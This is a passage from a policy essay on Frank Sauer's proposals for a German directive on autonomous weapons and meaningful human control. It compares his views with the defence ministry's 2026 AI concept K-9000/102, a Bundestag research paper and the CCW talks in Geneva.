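The American directive also differs in content from what Sauer wanted. In Metis' 2018 study *The security-policy effects of digitisation*, he took his definition of a fully autonomous weapon from the directive and from the ICRC. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 version, which Heller quotes, counts weapons as autonomous if they can "select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", even if operators can override them. It regulates these weapons but does not forbid them. Hansen and Sauer also criticised the strategy behind the directive, concluding in *Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2019) that it would bring no net gain in security in the medium and long run. The American example therefore shows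 that a large military power can write such a document, but not that it can operate under limits as strict as Sauer's.

### Do people agree on the concepts?

The 2023 essay consists mainly of three theses. The first is that the conceptual basis of the debate is no longer in dispute. Sauer argues that serious participants now share his functional approach, which asks what the human does and what the machine does, when and where. He regards quarrels over the terms "automatic", "autonomous" and "killer robot" as a sideshow.

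The 2019 hearing is evidence against such a broad consensus. Mölling said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Sauer told the same subcommittee that Harpy was fully autonomous. Grünwald and Kehl agreed with Mölling, because they reserved the strict term for weapons that can pursue a goal amid unforeseen events in complex surroundings. The defence ministry, which would have to write the directive, was also outside the consensus because it still used its narrow 2014 definition. Sauer partly concedes this when he complains that papers from within the ministry's area of responsibility rely on outdated definitions.

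But he does not need everyone's agreement. A ministry can define the subject of its own directive, and Grünwald and Kehl wrote a long report without a strict definition because they judged that the legal and strategic questions did not require one. The more important disagreement is over how much people should control. Grünwald and Kehl report that the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement" to meaningful human control, reasoning that machines are sometimes faster and more precise, so less human involvement may even be desirable. Sauer's question about who does what leaves this open, so two governments could agree on the question and still write very different rules.

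### Two rules and many procedures

Sauer's second thesis is that the form of regulation is clear, and he reduces it to two rules. The first is that the Bundeswehr must keep meaningful human control over its weapons. The second is that it must forgo weapons that cannot guarantee such control and weapons directed solely at people, for instance by recognising their face, gait or body temperature. In Metis' *Uncrewed systems* (2022), Sauer credits the ICRC with proposing to reject weapons that target people in this way. Such a rule would forbid the imagined drone that hunts soldiers by body shape, which the ministry's definition of LAWS does not cover.

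Under his definition of control, a person must be able to foresee the weapon's effects and intervene at any time, and must be answerable for what the weapon does. The person does not have to steer the weapon by hand. Officers would then turn the two rules into tactics and procedures for each setting, "from the frigate to the infantry platoon".

Mölling did not think human control was the obvious way to regulate these weapons. He feared that weapons just short of a ban could destabilise a crisis as badly as forbidden ones, especially in combination with ordinary forces, and that a ban would speed up the development of such weapons. He advised the government to also consider limits on their number and range. The limits would cover any system that might be destabilising until someone dispelled the suspicion. A policy built on control alone has a serious gap, since a thousand fast drones can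 frighten a neighbour even if an officer approves every strike. A national directive could hardly close that gap, because Germany would want its rivals to accept the same limits.

Another difficulty is that the rules leave most of the hard decisions to the procedures. Sauer gives two clear cases. The crew of the frigate under missile attack keeps control without approving each shot, while infantry using a loitering munition in a town must select and attack the targets themselves, for ethical and legal reasons. A munition sent against tanks in open country, far from civilians, falls between these cases. The Böll task force would have required a person to approve the attack. By 2023 Sauer was writing that all weapons other than autonomous anti-personnel systems could attack military targets as long as human control remained. Because control no longer means approving each shot, this seems to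 allow an autonomous attack on a tank with its crew inside.

His wording on life-and-death decisions also softened. In 2019 he said that people must normally decide on every engagement, while in 2023 he said that a responsible army would *möglichst* (if possible) not delegate such decisions to machines. The softer wording suits a document that has to cover many situations, but it also makes the procedures more important, and armed forces seldom publish those. Outsiders could read the directive and still not know what the Bundeswehr permits in the case of the tanks.

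### How control came to depend on the situation

Sauer told the Bundestag in 2019 that no single standard of human control exists. The Metis studies, which he wrote mainly for practitioners, show what he had in mind. One of them, *Uncrewed systems*, is half background and recommendations and half a short story about a future exercise. Two walking robots find an enemy artillery position, the command system proposes weapons, and a German major, Erkan Güler, reviews every target before he confirms the attack. Thirty-four seconds later, simulated howitzers open fire and six loitering munitions set off. Sauer explains that Güler can check each target because he has a time advantage over the enemy and knows the ground in detail. The story therefore offers little evidence about how an officer with neither advantage would manage.

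In their 2024 study of that officer, Sauer and Werner borrow two figures from Greek mythology that other writers had already applied to warfare. The centaur, a human head directing an animal's body, represents an arrangement in which the person judges and decides while the machine supplies senses and strength. One example is a loitering munition that helps to find a target and attacks only after someone who knows the situation has critically examined the target. The minotaur, a bull's head on a human body, represents an arrangement in which a command system produces targets faster than anyone can examine them. The operator, pressed for time, approves one every few seconds or minutes without understanding what is being attacked or why.

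The minotaur's operator formally approves every attack, which satisfies level 3, the task force's minimum, but Sauer and Werner now deny that such approval amounts to control. The frigate's crew does have control, even though it does not approve individual shots. Measuring control by what a person understands and can influence is therefore better than counting approvals. It is also harder to check, because an inspector can more easily establish that someone pressed a button than what that person understood. Sauer and Werner rely on training, well-designed displays and realistic trials to keep operators attentive, and they offer no general blueprint.

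### Minefields as a test case

In October 2024 Sauer connected weapon autonomy with counter-mobility, the military term for slowing or stopping an enemy's advance. *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer, 2024) begins with the Ukrainian offensive of 2023, when advancing troops ran into vast and brutally effective Russian minefields in the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions. Mines are also a good test of his idea of control, because a mine explodes when something sets it off, without anyone approving the attack.

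An army that wants to block a field against tanks can lay anti-vehicle mines or keep loitering munitions overhead that recognise and attack tanks. Under Sauer's three conditions from 2023, the two options compare as follows.

| Condition | Anti-vehicle mine | Loitering munition over the same field |
|---|---|---|
| People can foresee the effects | They know the place and the trigger, but not who will drive there months later | They know the situation during a short flight, but the enemy may fool the software |
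| People can intervene | Not with an ordinary mine, short of clearing it | Yes, while the radio link holds |
| Someone is answerable | The officer who ordered the minefield, if records survive | The officer who ordered the flight |

The munition uses far more advanced software than an anti-vehicle mine, but people may still control it better. An army that lays such mines therefore cannot reject the munition just because no person approves each strike. It could reject the munition because it is easier to deceive or can cover much more ground.

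The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* draws a bolder conclusion from mines. It argues that a mine is fully autonomous once it is placed, so democracies have used autonomous weapons for decades, and asking whether they should misses the point. Newer mines, such as the American Quickstrike, are at least designed to distinguish combatants from others and should harm fewer bystanders than old ones. That comparison is fair, but the appeal to precedent is weaker, because many states have banned anti-personnel mines over the harm they do to civilians.

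In his 2023 essay, Sauer counts the early twentieth-century ban on unanchored sea mines as an old example of the wish to keep weapons under human control. But the Hague Convention of 1907 left a loophole that allowed such mines if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A procedure for loitering munitions could work similarly, with limits on the area, the duration and the kind of target.

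### Would Germany fight at a disadvantage?

Sauer's case depends most on his third thesis, that regulation brings no military disadvantage. He reasons that the Bundeswehr does not want autonomous anti-personnel weapons anyway, and that it may use all others against military targets if it keeps control. Where speed is decisive, as on the frigate, control does not require a person to approve each shot. Where a person does have to choose the target, as in the town, soldiers have their own reasons to want this, because they would be standing near a weapon that copes badly with unfamiliar situations. Sauer and Werner also cite survey experiments in which American soldiers were more sceptical of autonomous weapons than the general public was.

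Critics worry about an enemy that accepts no such limits. A reply in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on security, quotes Brecher, Niemi and Hill, who feared that legal and ethical constraints put American forces "at risk of suffering a decisive military disadvantage". The reply calls this a false choice and notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Germany could not use that answer if its own rules were stricter. Mölling argued that Article 87a of the Basic Law, which covers armed forces for defence, requires the Bundeswehr to be able to avoid defeat even by an opponent whose weapons are increasingly autonomous.

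Altmann, who wants a ban, gives a concrete example of the worry. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds. If two fleets of armed drones face each other at that distance, a human supervisor who holds fire when in doubt will lose the drones in a real attack. Altmann concludes that states should forbid such fleets, because programming them to react at once could start a war by mistake. But his example also shows that human control can be a disadvantage in battle. Sauer's exception for the frigate covers part of this problem, since the drones would also be defending themselves. However, they might well be shooting at other aircraft as well as missiles.

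Jamming is a harder case for the directive. Sauer told the Bundestag that one advantage of autonomous weapons is that they work without a radio link. But his definition of control requires that a human be able to intervene at any time, which is impossible without a link. Russia's Lancet munition received a software update that lets it select and attack targets by itself, making it immune to jamming on its final approach. Sauer and Werner reply that NATO forces would never have certified it as fit for use. They may be right, and an unreliable weapon also wastes ammunition and endangers its own side. Still, a NATO army that rejects such a weapon needs another way to hit the same target despite jamming. The directive could drop the requirement for intervention at any time and accept limits on place and time that the crew sets before launch. Little would be lost, but control would then mean much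 the same as programming a kill box.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the technology. In 2023 Sauer cited self-driving cars, which had fallen short of expectations. That example is now out of date, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. His doubts may still be justified, since deliberate deception by an enemy is harder for machines to handle than city traffic, but he cannot assume that machines will stay bad at the tasks he wants to leave to people.

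Sauer's earlier work contains a more defensible version of the thesis. In 2021 he acknowledged that restraint would mean giving up a military advantage, calling the value of autonomy "hard to forego", but argued that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the benefits. He argued similarly in International Reports' *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, when an interviewer asked whether the West might fall behind China. He answered that each state's fear of falling behind was real, but that the shared risk of uncontrolled escalation was far greater and that China knew it too. This is a strong argument for a treaty but a weaker one for a German directive, because German restraint alone would leave everyone else's fast weapons in place.

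Sauer and Werner see no reason for officials to fear that a directive would close off options Germany later needs, as long as the text keeps to general principles. They add that the ministry could update it at any time, as the United States, Britain and the Netherlands do with theirs. This flexibility makes the directive easier to adopt, but it would also let the ministry loosen the limits as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics at home and partners in Geneva would therefore have to judge Germany's commitment partly by how often the text changed and whether the changes loosened or tightened the limits.

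## The defence ministry's 2026 rules and Sauer's response

In February 2026 the Bundestag approved the purchase of loitering munitions for the Bundeswehr, after earlier coalitions had hesitated for years to arm drones at all. Some of the new weapons use AI to find targets, so Germany now had to decide in practice how much to leave to software. The right-wing opposition party AfD asked the government eighteen questions on the subject. The reply of 1 April, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government rejects fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions, which presumably include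 the new munitions.

This is closer to Sauer's thinking than the ministry's definition of LAWS is, because a weapon need not learn or be built to kill people to fall under the ban. But the government did not explain what control requires. Asked who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, it replied that it could only assess concrete cases. It referred the AfD to the defence ministry's new AI concept, which runs to 46 pages plus annexes.

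### What K-9000/102 requires

The concept, numbered K-9000/102, took effect on 9 April 2026. A public version, available by August, is only "largely" based on the classified text, so the rules soldiers work with may differ from it. The concept covers everything from weapons to office software, and much of it concerns training, procurement and data protection. The defence ministry tells its staff to make responsible use of AI possible and not to restrict or delay it substantially.

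The ministry's rules cover human control in two short passages. The first begins with the Paris declaration of February 2025, in which Germany committed itself to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of force. The ministry then distinguishes human control from human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

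Interaction here seems to mean something a person does during the attack, such as approving a target. Control can also come from earlier decisions about where the weapon may operate and what it may attack. Sauer drew the same distinction in 2023 with his example of the frigate. The distinction is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the ministry's chapter, which describes AI as a tool that supports decisions and not an "autonomous decider". The two are consistent only if the decision that matters is the one to launch the weapon. In August the Bundeswehr (2026) told the public that people would continue to make the important decisions. It is unclear whether these include picking one vehicle out of several.

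The second passage, section 3.3.5, is more specific. The ministry concedes that states do not yet agree on how to put human control into practice, and sets out what Germany and France understand by it. Control over weapons with autonomous AI functions exists if, among other things, people:

- have appropriate training;
- understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
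- can evaluate and monitor its reliability;
- set and validate the rules for its use;
- fix a precise frame for each mission, including its goal, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- ensure through tests and certification that the weapon is reliable, safe and predictable, and protect it from unwanted access;
- carry out the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol demands for new weapons;
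- take responsibility for the decision to use it, for the limits they set and for any violation of international humanitarian law;
- use it only within a responsible human chain of command.

The frame set for each mission is the main constraint in an actual attack. It closely resembles the Brimstone missile's kill box, so a crew could use Brimstone in its fire-and-forget mode and still meet every condition. The table compares the passages on human control with what Sauer had asked for by 2023.

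| Sauer's request | Public version of K-9000/102 |
|---|---|
| An official public text for the whole Bundeswehr | Yes, but based on a classified one |
| A definition that turns on selecting and attacking targets | No, the ministry keeps its narrow definition of LAWS |
| People can foresee the weapon's effects | Yes |
| People can intervene at any time | Not among the listed conditions |
| Someone is answerable | Yes |
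| No weapons directed solely at people | Not among the listed conditions; people only have to fix the types of target |
| Procedures for each setting | A brief comparison of air and sea with cities |

The lack of a rule on weapons directed at people is the more serious gap. If Sauer is right that the Bundeswehr does not want such weapons anyway, the ministry could have included the rule without giving up anything the Bundeswehr wants. Under the current list, an officer could enter "enemy infantry" as the type of target and meet the requirements, although the law of war would still limit the attack.

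Other parts of the concept also affect control. Software is to record inputs, system changes and AI decisions in storage that nobody can alter. This resembles Altmann's proposal for proving afterwards that a person directed an attack, though the ministry intends the records mainly for its own audits. The ministry also wants to be able to retrain models on new data and, once they pass validation again, load them onto weapons and other platforms during a mission. That may be necessary against an enemy who changes tactics every week, but it makes the weapon harder for operators to understand, because the software may have changed since they trained with it.

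### Which rules did Sauer welcome?

On 29 May the news service Table.Briefings reported in *AI guidelines* (2026) that the ministry had produced guidelines after years of work and explained how it planned to ensure human oversight of autonomous systems. It is uncertain whether these guidelines are K-9000/102 or a separate document, though a single document seems somewhat more likely. The dates fit K-9000/102, which had been in force for seven weeks. In November the defence journalist Thomas Wiegold also mentioned only the AI concept when he described the German approach in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (2026). On the other hand, Eckert writes of new "concept papers" in the plural. The government had also announced in April that guidelines would follow from the concept, although it was answering a question about how the Bundeswehr weighs the risks of using AI against those of not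 using it.

It is also unclear whether Sauer was responding to K-9000/102 or to a separate document. On 15 July 2026 he published *Endlich! Zeitgemäße Regeln für den Umgang mit Waffenautonomie* ("Finally: Proper Rules for Dealing with ..." in his own list of publications) in Tagesspiegel Background, a specialist news briefing. A day later he and Vanessa Vohs published *Bye bye, human in the loop* in the foreign policy journal Internationale Politik, with a subtitle that also uses "finally" about the new rules. The titles express approval, and the second links the rules to the end of the "human in the loop" formula. If the articles concern a separate document, the gaps in K-9000/102 do not count against Sauer's verdict.

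Sauer had used the word *zeitgemäß* (literally "up to date") before, when he complained in 2023 that Germany had no up-to-date, binding, official strategy for using autonomous weapons. K-9000/102 is official and binds the ministry's staff, who "must" ensure human control, but it gives nobody outside the ministry a way to enforce this.

Sauer's doubts about the loop formula go back at least to his 2024 study with Julian Werner, in which he no longer counted hurried approval as control.

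### Ship defence and suppressing fire

In September 2026 Eckert, a reporter for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, asked the ministry which steps of an attack a human must decide. The spokeswoman replied that nothing general could be said about the "concrete meaning of human control". She wrote that people still decide whether to use military force, but that how far a weapon's partly autonomous functions may be used depends on the case. Eckert concludes that a weapon may now act by itself as long as a person is involved somewhere in the chain.

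That description of K-9000/102 is too strong. Having a person somewhere in the chain would not satisfy section 3.3.5, because people also have to limit the weapon's targets, area and time. But the spokeswoman could have pointed to those limits, and Eckert does not report that she did.

The official position has changed less since 2020 than Eckert suggests. He contrasts the concept with a government statement from that year, which said a human had to decide, control and answer for "the use as such with its limits and conditions". Even under that statement, a person could have decided on the mission and its limits and left the rest to the weapon. The government also said in 2020 that the decision to use lethal force must remain with humans, and the spokeswoman's sentence in 2026 is almost the same. But the ministry now admits what the position allows, and it gave Eckert two examples.

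The first example is a ship whose defences, once a person has released them, engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own. This is close to Sauer's frigate, and he would presumably accept most of it, except for the attack boats, which may have crews. In 2021 he was willing to endanger the pilots of attacking aircraft only if the ship could not be saved without automatic fire, and the ministry's example does not include that condition.

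The second example is suppressing fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, which could take place without further human interaction. Eckert calls it the more explosive of the two, and it is, because there are people in the positions. Soldiers use suppressing fire to force an enemy to take cover. They usually aim at a place and not at individuals they have identified, so the example could describe two very different arrangements:

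1. A commander marks the enemy position and a machine fires at it. The machine has selected nothing, and the case hardly differs from ordinary artillery.
2. The machine finds the position itself, for instance from muzzle flashes, and opens fire. It then performs both critical functions against human beings.

The word "further" implies that a person has already done something, but leaves unclear what. The second arrangement resembles using MANTIS to fire back, for which the 2018 task force wanted a commander to check the location first. Under Sauer's 2023 conditions, automatic fire might be acceptable in open country if the soldiers could foresee its effects and stop it, but in a town they would have to choose the targets themselves.

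The ministry can argue that the soldiers may die while someone waits for approval, and that a commander who knows where they are and that no civilians are near can set the limits beforehand. But a commander often knows least about the situation when troops are cut off.

### What the law requires

The legal scholar Christian Marxsen has a more basic objection. In November 2026 he wrote that AI in weapons raises fundamental questions nobody has resolved, and that "relevant human control" needs a more precise definition. He wants Germany to work hard for international regulation.

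Section 3.3.5 is the closest the ministry comes to a reply, and it was meant as a proposal to other states as well as a rule for the Bundeswehr. Marxsen's objection applies to this list too. It requires "appropriate" training and a "precise" frame for a mission, but sets no maximum duration or area. Sauer would probably say that the procedures for each setting should determine those limits, because an hour may be reasonable over the open sea and far too long over a town. But unless those procedures exist and somebody outside the unit can examine them, the officer in charge decides what counts as "precise".

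The Bundestag's researchers addressed the question in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper they finished on 6 November for one member of parliament. They report that most working definitions are functional, much like Sauer's. This supports his claim that the approach has prevailed among specialists, though evidently not in the ministry. The criteria they discuss for effective control include understanding, foreseeability, the ability to intervene and responsibility. Of these, only the ability to intervene is missing from the ministry's list.

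Their conclusion, which Wiegold quotes at length, nevertheless helps the ministry. They find that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves. International humanitarian law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in, and how much human intervention it requires depends mainly on the technology and on what the particular weapon can do. The result of an attack has to comply with the law, whether a person or a machine decided on the attack.

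This standard is very different from the dignity argument of the 2018 report, which no good result can outweigh. The researchers were describing international humanitarian law, while the 2018 argument rested on the German constitution, so both could be right. But someone who accepts the dignity argument cannot take the paper as showing that a weapon that selects people as targets is acceptable.

### When the radio link fails

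On 24 November, shortly after the Bundeswehr had begun tactical trials of its loitering munitions, media reports presented the paper as a warning about them. Wiegold disagreed, pointing out that the paper concerns autonomous weapons in general and that the Bundeswehr's munitions look comparatively unproblematic by its standards. A person supervises how they acquire and assign targets, but the software does much of this work and the operator only confirms it. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon can fly the last stretch to its target alone.

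The researchers write that human control does not automatically disappear once nobody can intervene. In such cases, they report, experts demand that the weapon be confined to a specific target that someone identified beforehand, rather than working from a general target profile. The area and time in which it acts alone must be extremely small, and it must switch itself off or return when it reaches those limits. Its behaviour must remain predictable even if a sensor fails. The researchers also describe a looser standard, under which use without continuous supervision is conceivable if the weapon's options are limited in time and space, and if people can predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area and establish in advance that the attack will be lawful.

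Sauer told Wiegold, with whom he co-hosts a security podcast, that this made clear that loitering munitions pose no problem of control when used correctly. He is right about a munition that loses contact after an operator has confirmed its target. A person selected the target, and the munition only completes the attack, much like a missile that cannot be recalled.

The harder case is a munition that loses contact while it is still searching. If it then attacks any tank it finds within its area, it may meet the looser standard, and it can meet the ministry's list, which requires people to fix only the *types* of target. It does not meet the stricter requirement of a concrete target. Sauer's brief comment does not distinguish the two cases. It suggests that he no longer insists, as he did in 2023, on a human being able to intervene at any time, since a jammed munition cannot meet that condition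 in either case. This concession is reasonable and removes the conflict between his definition of control and the military use of autonomy to counter jamming. But control now depends mostly on what "used correctly" means. By Sauer's account, hurried approval would not count as correct use, even if the link never fails.

### Geneva without a treaty

The German delegation made a similar argument at the CCW talks in Geneva, where, according to Eckert, it said that permanent direct human control is not necessary. Fersen, writing for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, an advocacy group, accused Germany of leaving itself a way out and demanded that every step in the use of military force remain in human hands. Sauer's position is closer to the delegation's, because Fersen's demand would forbid the automatic defence of ships, which Sauer has always wanted to keep in some form.

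The experts' session ended on 5 September, after a night of bargaining, with the 128 member states adopting the non-binding text by consensus. The United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording until the end, and the United States mainly wanted latitude on human judgement. Fersen also cites a complaint that the late changes weakened the safeguards for civilians. Still, the text could have opened the way to treaty negotiations. Under the two-track approach the talks had been following, states would ban weapons that are unpredictable or aimed directly at people, and restrict the targets, area and duration of all others. The ministry's list covers much of the second track but omits the ban on targeting people.

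The review conference opened on 16 November. In *Maschine am Abzug* (2026), Lena Rohrbach called it perhaps the last chance to prohibit automated killing. The Bundestag's researchers had thought a binding protocol unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. Wiegold reports that the planned negotiations on limits for autonomous weapons failed the week the conference opened.

Sauer had at times taken part in the CCW process as an expert, and the failure supports his advice not to wait for it. The ministry's plans are more modest than his hope that German rules would help win over other states. In K-9000/102 the BMVg wants NATO and the EU to develop common standards for testing and approving military AI. It will add national requirements only where they are legally or politically unavoidable, so that German systems stay compatible with allied ones.
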